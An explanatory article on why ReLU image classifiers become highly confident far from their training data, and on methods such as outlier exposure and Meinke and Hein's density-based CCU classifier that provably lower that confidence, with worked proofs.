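# Classifiers with provably low confidence far from their training data

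## Why can a classifier be certain about inputs unlike its training data?

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Its developers train it on labelled examples of the data they want it to sort, called the in-distribution. It returns probabilities for any input of the right size, including pictures that belong to none of its classes. Standard classifiers often assign out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which do not come from the in-distribution, to one class with near certainty. For a large family of neural networks, this follows mathematically from the architecture. Since 2019, several groups have developed classifiers whose probabilities provably approach an equal split over the classes as an input moves away from the training data.

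Most machine learning assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption, and it often fails outside the laboratory. A system can hand a doubtful input to a human operator or switch to a safe state, as Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) suggest in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, but only if the classifier's output marks the input as doubtful.

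### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a neural network with M classes produces M numbers, one per class, with no limit on their size. These are the logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_M(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{M} e^{f_r(x)}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq k} e^{f_r(x) - f_k(x)}}$$

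The second form shows that only the gaps between logits matter. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while with two classes, a logit that is 10 higher than the other gets a probability of 0.99995. The classifier's confidence is the highest of the M probabilities. It cannot fall below 1/M, the uniform confidence, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.1 for ten.

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p_y(x)$ over the training examples, where $y$ is the correct label. This loss doesn't directly constrain the output on any other input. The classifier estimates the probability of a label given the input, and it can do this very well without estimating the input's density, which measures how common such inputs are. The density is a function on the input space that is high where data crowd together and close to zero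 in empty regions. Its integral over a region is the probability that a random in-distribution input lands there.

Researchers who use confidence to detect OOD inputs usually score the result by AUC, the chance that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUC depends only on how the inputs rank by confidence, so it can be high even when confidence on OOD inputs is too high. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on handwritten digits and ran it on pictures of clothing. Its mean confidence on the clothing was 0.654, more than six times the 0.1 of a uniform prediction over the ten classes. The AUC was still 97.2%, because its confidence on digits was even higher, with a mean of 0.991.

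### Why the network is linear far out

The theorem in the same paper concerns ReLU networks. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, t): it leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each hidden unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies this function. For any particular input, every unit is therefore either on, with the sum as its output, or off, with an output of zero. Hold the pattern of on and off units fixed, and what remains is a chain of weighted sums and constants, which collapses into a single one:

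$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Here V is a matrix with one row $v_k$ for each class, and a holds one constant $a_k$ for each class.

A different pattern gives a different V and a. The inputs that share a pattern form a region, and each hidden unit contributes one flat boundary to it. The region is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so it has finitely many regions. Convolutions, residual connections and average pooling are linear, so they don't change this. Leaky ReLU (which lets through a small fraction of a negative number) and max pooling add bends but still leave finitely many regions. Because finitely many regions cover an infinite space, some of them extend to infinity.

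In the simplest example, the input is a single number x and there are two classes, with logits x and −x. A ReLU network can compute these exactly, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and it is linear on each of two unbounded regions, the positive and negative half-lines. Suppose the training data lie between −1 and 1, with positive numbers in the first class and negative numbers in the second. The logits differ by 2|x|, so the confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-2|x|})$.

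| Distance of x from 0 | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 1 (edge of the training data) | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 |

At x = 5, five times as far out as any training point, the classifier is more confident than it is on any training point. If its confidence is used to detect inputs beyond the training range, the AUC is exactly zero, because every such input gets higher confidence than every training input. More training makes this worse. The two classes are perfectly separable, so a steeper slope always lowers the loss, and the slope can keep rising for as long as training continues.

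### The theorem and its proof

Hein and colleagues proved that the example is typical. Suppose a ReLU network has logits Vx + a on each region, and V has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost every input x, the probability of some class at the point αx tends to 1 as α grows to infinity.

1. The ray ends up in a single region. Follow the point αx outward as α increases. It cannot leave a region and later return, because the region is convex and would have to contain everything in between. With finitely many regions there are finitely many crossings, and after the last one the rest of the ray lies in one region.
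2. In that region each logit is a straight line in α, namely $f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$. The inner product $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is the slope of class k's logit along the ray.
3. One slope is the steepest. Classes l and m have equal slopes only when $\langle v_l - v_m, x \rangle = 0$. Since the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat surface through the origin, one dimension smaller than the input space and with zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of classes and finitely many regions, so almost every x has one steepest class k.
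4. The gap to every other class grows without limit. For any l other than k, $f_l(\alpha x) - f_k(\alpha x)$ is a negative slope times α plus a constant, which tends to minus infinity. Every exponential in the second form of softmax then vanishes, and $p_k$ tends to 1.

Confidence approaches 1 exponentially fast as α grows. If γ is the gap between the steepest slope and the next steepest, and c is the largest of the differences $a_l - a_k$, then on the final region confidence is within $(M-1)e^{c - \gamma\alpha}$ of 1. The same argument works for a ray that starts at a training image instead of the origin, in any direction.

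The condition that no two rows are identical is stronger than the proof needs. Only a tie for the steepest slope in an unbounded region can stop confidence from tending to 1, so ties between other classes or in bounded regions don't matter. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of such a tie in a three-class network with a single input number, where two logits rise in parallel to the right and confidence there does not tend to 1. If j classes share the steepest slope, the probabilities of the others go to 0 and confidence tends to at least 1/j, which is 0.5 for a two-way tie, even in a ten-class network. For confidence to fall to the uniform value of 1/M in a network with M classes, all M slopes and all M constants along the ray have to agree. Hein and colleagues find it "hardly imaginable" that a normally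 trained network has even two identical rows, unless its output is constant.

### What "almost every direction" leaves out

In the one-dimensional example, the only exception is x = 0. With more input dimensions, the exceptions are rays along which the two leading logits rise at the same rate. These rays run parallel to a decision boundary, the surface on which the two classes tie. Confidence is low in a band around this boundary. Within one region, the gap between the two logits depends only on the distance from the boundary, so the band keeps the same width however far it extends. As the distance R from the origin grows, the share of inputs at that distance that lie inside the band therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/R. In practice, "almost every" means that a random direction eventually leaves the band, though one at a small angle to the boundary may do so only far from the origin.

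*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies what happens when one feature grows while the others stay fixed, as can easily happen through an error in a patient's record. The input then moves along a coordinate axis, and a result about almost all directions may not hold for that particular axis. The paper therefore adds the conditions that, in the final region, V has no zero entries and the column of V for the growing feature has no two equal entries. Confidence then tends to 1 again. The first condition fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the axis. On the paper's two-dimensional toy data, about 6.3% of the plotted points lay in a region whose V had a zero entry, all in one corner of the plot.

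### Rescaling the outputs

Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence on ordinary test data, divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. The slopes shrink by the same factor but stay unequal, so confidence still approaches 1, only over T times the distance. In the one-dimensional example, T = 10 lowers the confidence at x = 5 to 0.73, but at x = 50 it is back up to 0.99995. This temperature also lowers confidence at the edge of the training data from 0.88 to 0.55. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows the same effect in a two-class toy problem, where a network with its temperature tuned in the standard way is still overconfident far from the data.

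Averaging several networks can change the confidence far from the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that it will be low. Ulmer and Cinà show that, under their conditions, the uncertainty scores of ensembles and networks with random dropout approach a constant as a feature grows. If each network approaches full confidence in some class, the average confidence in a class approaches the share of networks that favor it, such as 0.8 when four out of five agree. Far from the data, the score therefore reflects how much the networks happen to disagree in that direction and barely changes with distance.

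### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced, changes the training itself. The developer picks an out-distribution, a stand-in collection of other inputs such as a large and varied set of photographs, and adds a second term to the loss. For an out-distribution input z the term is

$$-\frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \log p_l(z)$$

which is smallest when every class gets probability 1/M.

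Outlier exposure works well on standard tests. Meinke and colleagues compared it with plain training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a general photo collection as the out-distribution. AUC rose from 93.8% to 97.3% against pictures of house numbers and from 93.1% to 100% against pictures of classrooms, while accuracy fell only from 95.01% to 94.91%. Outlier exposure did not help with the harder task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, where AUC was 77.7% with plain training and 77.4% with outlier exposure.

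Hein and colleagues tried a related method with noise images as the out-distribution. A CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, which matches a uniform prediction over the ten classes to three decimals. But when they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the image with the highest confidence, the mean rose to 0.985. When they included the same kind of search in training, mean confidence after a stronger search was 0.112. The extra loss term therefore lowers confidence at the points it covers, and adding the search to training also lowers it around them.

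Those outliers all lie at finite distances, though, and the trained ReLU network still has some slope in each outer region. Suppose outlier training shrinks the gap between two logits almost to zero at the outliers, but beyond them the gap grows by 0.01 per unit of distance. A thousand units further out, the gap is about 10 and confidence is back up to 0.99995. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) shows this on a two-class toy problem, where the confidence of a network trained with outlier exposure drops just outside the data, then rises again farther out.

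A classifier trained with outliers can still be confident far from its training data, depending on where the outliers are. Vernekar and colleagues trained a network on two round clusters of points in the plane, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and tested it over a square extending to 50 in each direction. When the training outliers were close around the clusters, the network was highly confident at many points far away. When they were spread over the whole square, it separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution points effectively. Samples can fill a square in the plane, but a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph has 3,072 dimensions, and no collection of outliers comes near to filling that space.

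Hein and colleagues also measured how far a random noise image must be scaled up before the network reaches 99.9% confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 for the plain network and 45.3 for the network trained with the search. On CIFAR-100 it was 9.9 for both, so the extra training made no difference. On the handwritten digits, the extra training raised it from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$. No real input will be scaled that far, so in that case the theorem still holds but has little practical importance.

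Both Hein and colleagues and Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, conclude that only a change of architecture can avoid the phenomenon. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because some ReLU networks do have uniform confidence far from the training data. Two hidden layers are enough to compute max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|), which is exactly zero outside a bounded set, and a network can build its logits from such functions. Every row of V is then zero in the outer region, so all rows are identical and the theorem does not apply. But ordinary training has no mechanism for reaching such weights, and any remaining difference in slope, however small, restores the limit of 1. Hein and colleagues call it "completely open" how training could enforce identical rows. Since a guarantee needs exact equality, in practice it still requires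 a change of architecture.

Adding a "reject" class for outliers has a related problem. It adds one more logit to the same kind of network, so by the theorem one class still wins far out along each ray, but the theorem doesn't determine which. Vernekar and colleagues recommend a reject class, and in their two-dimensional experiment it won far from the data even though the training outliers lay only near the clusters. However, they say they cannot guarantee this.

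### Smooth activations and bounded images

The proof requires the network to be linear on each of finitely many regions, so it does not cover networks with smooth activations. In experiments by Vernekar and colleagues, networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, still gave high confidence to points far from the training data, but to fewer of them. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs for each input, also keeps the logits bounded. Bounded logits prevent confidence from converging to 1, but if the bound allows a gap of 10 between logits, confidence can still reach 0.99995.

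Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their result extends to the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that the extension is not automatic. They measured a GELU network that diverged on both sides, although the shape of a single GELU unit, nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, suggests divergence on one side only. One should expect divergence on both sides, since a hidden layer normally contains units that face each way.

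For a plain feedforward GELU network without normalisation, the same limit holds along a ray. The input to each first-layer unit is a slope times α plus a constant. As α grows, the unit's output approaches that same line if the slope is positive and approaches zero if it is negative. If the slope is zero, the output is constant. In every case the output approaches a straight line, and the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the logits. The slopes of the logits are the logits of a ReLU network with the same weights and no biases, evaluated at the ray's direction. In any direction where that network has a single top class, confidence tends to 1.

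The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image cannot be scaled without limit. The evidence for images is experimental. Hein and colleagues projected their scaled-up noise images back into the permitted range. Networks with ordinary training gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images, depending on the dataset. After training with the search, the share was zero for the digits and CIFAR-100, 3.4% for CIFAR-10, and 50.2% for the house numbers. Better training can therefore help a lot within the permitted range, but it guarantees nothing about untested inputs.

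### What a proof could promise instead

Ideally, the opposite of the theorem would hold, and confidence would approach 1/M as an input moves away from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that radial-basis-function networks, an older design that computes its logits from distances to the training points, behave this way. For modern networks, proofs of low confidence vary in strength.

Under a limit guarantee, confidence approaches 1/M as an input moves off to infinity, but the guarantee doesn't specify a distance. Meinke and colleagues prove this for a classifier joined to a small second network. Under a distance guarantee, confidence is within a stated margin of 1/M for every input beyond a stated distance from the training data. Meinke and Hein prove this for a classifier joined to two density models. A ball certificate caps confidence for every input within a given radius of one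 chosen input, but not beyond that radius. The chosen input may be quite close to the training data.

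## How are a classifier and two density models joined so that confidence must fall?

Meinke and Hein's certified certain uncertainty (CCU) classifier keeps an ordinary neural network and changes only the last step, where logits become probabilities. It adds two density models, one for the in-distribution and one for the out-distribution. The ratio of the two densities at an input determines how much weight the network's prediction gets. Far from the training data, that weight is close to zero, so the classifier gives all classes nearly equal probabilities.

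### Deriving the formula

Suppose every input comes from one of two sources, the in-distribution (i) with probability p(i) or the out-distribution (o) with probability p(o). The law of total probability splits the probability of a label y by source:

$$p(y|x) = p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i) + p(o|x)\,p(y|x,o)$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the input came from the in-distribution:

$$p(i|x) = \frac{p(i)\,p(x|i)}{p(i)\,p(x|i) + p(o)\,p(x|o)}$$

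Both equations hold for any two sources. Meinke and Hein add one modelling assumption: an out-distribution input has nothing to do with the task, so p(y|x,o) is 1/M for every class. Substituting this, dividing top and bottom by p(i) and writing λ for p(o)/p(i) gives the CCU formula:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x,i)\,p(x|i) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\,p(x|o)}{p(x|i) + \lambda\,p(x|o)}$$

Here p(y|x,i) is the network's softmax output, and p(x|i) and p(x|o) are the densities that the two models assign to the input. The constant λ is the number of out-distribution inputs the developer expects for each in-distribution one.

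Only the density ratio r = p(x|i)/p(x|o) matters, which is easier to see in an equivalent form:

$$p(y|x) = w\,p(y|x,i) + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{M}, \qquad w = \frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

The output is a weighted average of the network's predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution over the classes. The table shows this output for ten classes, λ = 1 and a network that gives its top class a probability of 0.99. The last column replaces 0.99 with 1, the upper limit for a softmax output.

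| Density ratio r | Weight w on the network | Confidence | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The cap in the last column, 1/M + w(M−1)/M, makes a proof possible because it does not depend on the network. Confidence cannot exceed it even where the network's softmax output approaches 1. To prove that confidence is low somewhere, it is enough to show that the density ratio there is small. For example, capping confidence at 1.1 times the uniform value requires a ratio below about 1/89 with ten classes and 1/989 with a hundred.

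The one-dimensional example from the previous section has logits x and −x. If the in-distribution density is a bell curve of width 1 centred at 0, and the out-distribution density is a bell curve of width 2 with the same centre, the density ratio is $2e^{-3x^2/8}$. With λ = 1, the confidence changes as follows.

| x | Plain network | CCU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 1 (edge of the training data) | 0.88 | 0.72 |
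| 3 | 0.998 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.5001 |

CCU also lowers confidence inside the training range, because the wider curve has some density there too.

### Why the predicted class stays the same

At a given input, w is the same for every class, so the formula multiplies all M softmax probabilities by one positive number and adds the same constant to each. This shrinks the gaps between classes without changing their order, so the predicted class stays the same. Applying the formula to a finished network therefore doesn't change its accuracy, apart from rounding when w is too small for the computer to represent. If the density models wrongly treat an ordinary test image as foreign, its predicted label stays the same and only the confidence falls. Accuracy can still change when the developer trains the network and the density models together, because this changes the network itself.

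The drawback is that low confidence can now have two causes. With ten classes, a confidence of 0.545 can mean that the network gave its top class a probability of 99% on an input with a density ratio of 1, or that it gave its top class only about 54.5% on a typical in-distribution picture. A user who sees only the confidence can't tell which it is.

### The two Gaussian mixtures

Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 100 bell-shaped components:

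$$p(x|i) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} \alpha_k\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(d(x,\mu_k)/\sigma_k\right)^2}, \qquad p(x|o) = \sum_{l=1}^{100} \beta_l\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(d(x,\nu_l)/\theta_l\right)^2}$$

The centres are μ and ν, the widths are σ and θ, and d is a distance defined in the next subsection. Every component has a 1/100 share of the total probability, so the constants α and β depend only on the widths and the distance. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, each centre has 3,072 coordinates, so the 100 centres and 100 widths give each mixture 307,300 adjustable numbers. The mixtures take raw pixels as input, not the network's internal features.

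The paper's formula for α and β contains an error. It uses the power D/2 for the determinant of the matrix that defines the distance, where D is the number of input dimensions, but a normalised density needs the power 1/2. This does not affect the method, because the factor is the same in all 200 components, so it cancels in the density ratio and adds only a constant to the training objective.

Meinke and Hein knew that a Gaussian mixture is a weak model of images. They considered variational autoencoders, normalizing flows and generative adversarial networks, three kinds of neural network that model images far better. They rejected these because the likelihood they assign far from the data cannot be controlled directly, and because other researchers had found such models assigning high likelihood to images unlike their training data. A short formula gives the density of every mixture component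 at any distance. However, the mixtures are too crude to separate a photograph of a cat from one of some other animal, and Meinke and colleagues say that CCU therefore gives no guarantee for inputs close to the in-distribution.

### The data-adapted distance

Plain Euclidean distance, which adds up squared pixel differences, is a poor measure of how different two images are. CCU rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it:

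$$d(x,y) = \left\| C^{-1/2}(x-y) \right\|$$

If the matrix C were the covariance matrix of the training images, a step of length t along a direction in which the images have standard deviation s would count as a distance of t/s. Photographs vary much more in overall brightness than in fine pixel-to-pixel noise, so adding noise would count as a much larger distance than a brightness change of the same size.

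A pixel that is black in every training image has zero variance, so with the plain covariance matrix any change to it would count as an infinite distance. Meinke and Hein therefore raise any eigenvalue (the variance along one of the matrix's main directions) that is below one millionth of the largest to that value. Standard deviations are square roots of variances, so a step in the least variable direction can count at most 1,000 times as much as an equal step in the most variable one. Meinke and Hein compute the covariance from randomly cropped images, with random mirror images added for the CIFAR photographs, and keep the matrix C fixed afterwards.

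Both mixtures use the same C, which helps the guarantee. If each mixture had its own matrix, the out-distribution could be wider in most directions but narrower in a few, and confidence could rise again along those few. With one shared distance, two components can be compared far from the data by their widths alone.

### One objective for the network and the mixtures

Since the model assigns a probability to every pair of image and label, Meinke and Hein fit the network, the centres and the widths together by maximum likelihood. For n in-distribution images $x_s$ with labels $y_s$ and N out-distribution images $z_t$, they maximise

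$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} \log p(y_s|x_s) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(m|z_t) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\log p(x_s) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{t}\log p(z_t)$$

where $p(x) = \big(p(x|i) + \lambda\,p(x|o)\big)/(1+\lambda)$ is the density of the two sources combined. Out-distribution images have no labels. Drawing labels at random would also work, but averaging over all M classes gives the same result in expectation with less noise. The out-distribution terms carry the factor λ because the likelihood counts each source by how often it occurs.

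The terms in p(x) push the mixtures to put density where the images are, but with λ = 1 these terms don't change if the two mixtures are swapped. The classification terms and the starting point keep each mixture tied to its own source. Meinke and Hein start the in-distribution mixture from a fit to the cropped training images and the out-distribution mixture from a fit to 20,000 outliers.

The classification terms affect the density ratio as well as the network. On a training image, a higher ratio improves the objective if the network gives the true class a probability above 1/M and worsens it if the probability is lower, so badly misclassified images lower the ratio. On an outlier, the objective is highest when the output is split equally among the classes, which either the network or the mixtures can produce. If the mixtures already bring w close to zero there, the network learns almost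 nothing from that outlier, and its own softmax output may stay confident even though the combined output is not.

### What remains without the densities

Dropping the terms in p(x) and replacing the CCU formula with the plain softmax gives the outlier exposure loss from the previous section, with λ as the weight of the outlier term. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) set λ to 0.5 for images to keep the loss of accuracy small. As a CCU prior, this value would mean one foreign input for every two ordinary ones.

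Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that the best classifier under the outlier exposure loss has the same form as CCU, with the true densities in place of the mixtures. At a fixed input, the loss is a cross-entropy between the network's output and a weighted sum of two targets, the true class probabilities with weight p(x|i) and an equal split across the classes with weight λp(x|o). Cross-entropy is smallest when the output equals the target, so the best output is that sum divided by the total weight.

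In theory, outlier training has the CCU formula as its optimum. This result assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the optimum, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence can be infinitely slow. It also covers only inputs where at least one of the two sources has some density. Elsewhere the loss contributes nothing, and the output depends on how the ReLU network extrapolates. CCU's explicit mixtures supply a density ratio at every point of the input space, including where there are no samples.

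### Keeping the out-distribution wider

In the one-dimensional example, CCU's confidence falls because the out-distribution curve is wider than the in-distribution curve. Swapping the widths raises the ratio at x = 5 from about 0.0002 to about 5,900, which returns the confidence to 0.9999. Equal widths don't guarantee low confidence either, because if the centres differ, the ratio grows exponentially in the direction from the out-distribution centre to the in-distribution centre.

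The guarantee therefore requires every out-distribution width θ to exceed every in-distribution width σ. This holds at initialization, but training can undo it. Far from the data, a single in-distribution component wider than all the out-distribution ones would dominate the ratio. After every gradient step, Meinke and Hein replace each θ with the larger of θ and twice the widest σ, which is stricter than the guarantee requires.

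They also treat the mixtures differently from the network in two other ways:

- **Learning rate.** The mixtures get a learning rate of 0.00001, while the networks for photographs start at 0.1. The reason is that the density terms are far larger than the classification terms. A bell curve of width 1 in 3,072 dimensions has an average log density of about −4,359, while the cross-entropy of a ten-class network that guesses is 2.3.
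- **Weight decay.** This common technique shrinks all parameters slightly at each step. Meinke and Hein call it crucial not to apply it to the mixtures, without giving a reason. The likely one is that it would drag the centres toward the all-zero image and shrink the widths, when both should follow the data.

Of these three measures, the proof requires only the rule on widths. The other two affect how well the mixtures fit the data, and so how far from the data the guarantee starts to apply.

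### Choosing the out-distribution

CCU uses images from the out-distribution in two ways. Training on them lowers the network's confidence on things that resemble photographs, as in outlier exposure, and they also determine the centres and widths of the out-distribution mixture. The proof holds for any collection of images as long as the widths obey the rule, but behaviour close to the training data depends heavily on the collection.

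Meinke and Hein discuss using a uniform density instead of training a model of the out-distribution. This is the least informative choice for pixel values between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 everywhere, so the density ratio becomes p(x|i). Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking inputs by their true density is equivalent to ranking them by an ideal detector that separates the in-distribution from uniform noise. This works poorly for photographs because a detector that can tell cats from noise may have learned very little about how cats differ from lorries.

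Instead, Meinke and Hein follow Hendrycks and colleagues in using 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures from the web, as a proxy for all images. Half of each training batch of 256 comes from Tiny Images, so 100 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images use about 5 million outliers, roughly 6% of the collection.

The collection is no longer available. An audit by Prabhu and Birhane, *Large image datasets* (2020), criticised its offensive noun classes and called for their removal. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, the collection included nearly 2,000 images labelled with a racial slur, and its creators took it offline, apologised and asked researchers to delete their copies. One reason they gave for not trying to clean it up, quoted in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), was that the images were so numerous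 and so small that "it can be difficult for people to visually recognize its content".

Neither CCU nor outlier exposure used the labels in Tiny Images, but Meinke and colleagues still switched to OpenImages, a public photo collection, for their main experiments and kept Tiny Images only for comparison with earlier work. On the hardest test, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution and CIFAR-10 as the out-distribution, outlier exposure had an AUC of 81.6% in Meinke and Hein's experiments with Tiny Images and 77.4% in the later ones with OpenImages. The two sets of experiments differ in other ways too, but Meinke and colleagues also report that every method they tried did worse on this pair with OpenImages. This may be because the CIFAR photographs came from Tiny Images, so outliers from that collection match them in everything except the subject.

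They left CCU out of their comparison, so it isn't clear how much CCU's results would change with a different collection. Anyone who rebuilds CCU now will need to choose a collection and refit the out-distribution mixture, which changes the distance at which the guarantee starts.

### λ is a stated prior

λ expresses a belief about how often foreign inputs will turn up in use. The data cannot determine it, because the developer decides how many outliers go into each batch. Meinke and Hein write that λ should in principle reflect how harmful overconfident predictions are, then set it to 1, which treats foreign and ordinary inputs as equally common. For their later classifier, Meinke and colleagues call an equal split "highly conservative" and think it very unlikely that so many inputs would be foreign in practice. They adjust the split by adding a constant Δ to the output of their in-versus-out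 network, which is equivalent to multiplying λ in CCU by $e^{-\Delta}$. For CIFAR-10 they use Δ = 3, or about one foreign input for every twenty ordinary ones. They chose this value by its effect on detection, since they had no data on how often foreign inputs occur.

Where the two densities are equal, CCU's confidence depends strongly on λ. With ten classes and a softmax confidence of 0.99, CCU's confidence falls from 0.91 at λ = 0.1 to 0.18 at λ = 10.

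For images, λ matters much less because the density ratio changes so quickly with distance. If there is one in-distribution component of width 1 and one out-distribution component of width 2, both with the same centre in 3,072 dimensions, the log density ratio at distance d from the centre is about 2,129 − 0.375d². With λ = 1, the weight on the network drops to one half at a distance of 75.35. Making λ ten times larger moves that point to 75.31. In this simple case, the widths and centres of the mixtures almost entirely determine where confidence falls.

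## What does the distance guarantee prove, and is the proof right?

Theorem 3.1 in Meinke and Hein gives a distance for any margin ε the developer chooses. If an input is at least that far from every training image, CCU gives no class a probability above (1 + ε)/M. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, confidence is at most 0.11. The argument behind the theorem is sound, but the printed distance is too short because its last term lacks a factor of √2. Even with this error, confidence still approaches 1/M as an input moves off to infinity.

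### The statement

The distance for an input z depends on one component from each mixture. From the in-distribution mixture, take the component whose centre is nearest to z when each distance is divided by that component's own width. Call its centre μ and its width σ. From the out-distribution mixture, take a component with centre ν, width θ and constant β, the number that multiplies its exponential. Let x* be the training image nearest to z, and define

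$$\Delta = \frac{\theta^2}{\sigma^2} - 1$$

which is 0 when the two widths are equal and 3 when the out-distribution component is twice as wide. Collect the other constants in one number,

$$L = \log\frac{(M-1)\sum_k \alpha_k}{\epsilon\lambda\beta}$$

where each α multiplies one of the in-distribution exponentials. Suppose every out-distribution width exceeds every in-distribution width, and suppose

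$$d(z,x^*) \ge d(x^*,\mu) + d(\mu,\nu)\left[\frac{2}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right] + \theta\sqrt{\frac{L}{\Delta}}$$

Then every class probability at z is at most (1 + ε)/M. This is the condition in the paper's appendix, in slightly different notation and with its error uncorrected.

The first term on the right allows for training images that lie away from the centre μ. The second allows for the two components having different centres. The last is the distance needed for the wider curve to exceed the narrower one by a large enough factor, and it is the only term that depends on ε.

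The right-hand side depends on z, because the nearest training image and μ may differ between inputs. Its largest value over all in-distribution components and training images is a single distance that works for all inputs. This value is finite because there are finitely many of both.

### From confidence to the density ratio

The proof begins with the cap that the CCU formula puts on confidence when the network is certain of its answer. In terms of the density ratio r at z, that cap gives

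$$p(y|z) \le \frac{1}{M}\left(1 + (M-1)\frac{r/\lambda}{1+r/\lambda}\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\left(1 + \frac{M-1}{\lambda}\,r\right)$$

The last step drops a denominator that is at least 1, so confidence is at most (1 + ε)/M whenever r ≤ ελ/(M − 1). For ten classes, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this requires r ≤ 1/90, which is only slightly stricter than the exact condition, r ≤ 1/89.

The same condition prevents any class from getting much less than its equal share of the probability. It keeps the network's weight w below ε/(M − 1), and the uniform part of the output gives each class (1 − w)/M. In the ten-class example, every probability lies between 0.0989 and 0.11.

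### Bounding the ratio with two components

The ratio has a sum of 100 exponentials on top and another 100 below. No exponential in the numerator is larger than the one for the component at μ, since that component has the smallest distance relative to its width. The numerator is therefore at most the sum of all the α constants times that one exponential. The denominator is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any single one of them. Together these give

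$$r \le \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k}{\beta}\,\exp\left(-\frac{d(z,\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d(z,\nu)^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

This expression still contains two distances, one to each centre. Write t for d(z, μ) and δ for d(μ, ν). By the triangle inequality, the direct route from z to ν is no longer than the detour through μ, so d(z, ν) ≤ t + δ. Substituting t + δ makes the exponent a quadratic in t:

$$-a t^2 + b t + c, \qquad a = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{2\theta^2},\quad b = \frac{\delta}{\theta^2},\quad c = \frac{\delta^2}{2\theta^2}$$

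If θ is larger than σ, then a is positive, so −at² eventually outweighs bt and c, and the ratio goes to zero, which proves the limit. It also follows that the confidence's excess over 1/M shrinks at least as fast as a bell curve in t, even while the network's own softmax output climbs toward 1.

### Solving for the distance

With L as in the theorem, the ratio is small enough when −at² + bt + c ≤ −L. Solving the quadratic gives

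$$t \ge \frac{b}{2a} + \sqrt{\frac{b^2}{4a^2} + \frac{c + L}{a}}$$

This assumes that L is positive, which is true for the mixtures in the paper with λ = 1 because a narrow component has a larger constant than a wide one.

Meinke and Hein then loosen the bound to get a simpler expression. The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so it is enough that

$$t \ge \frac{b}{a} + \sqrt{\frac{c}{a}} + \sqrt{\frac{L}{a}}$$

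The last step converts the condition on distance from the centre μ into one on distance from the training data. By the triangle inequality again, d(z, μ) ≥ d(z, x*) − d(x*, μ). So if z is farther from its nearest training image x* than the bound on t plus d(x*, μ), it is farther from μ than the bound on t.

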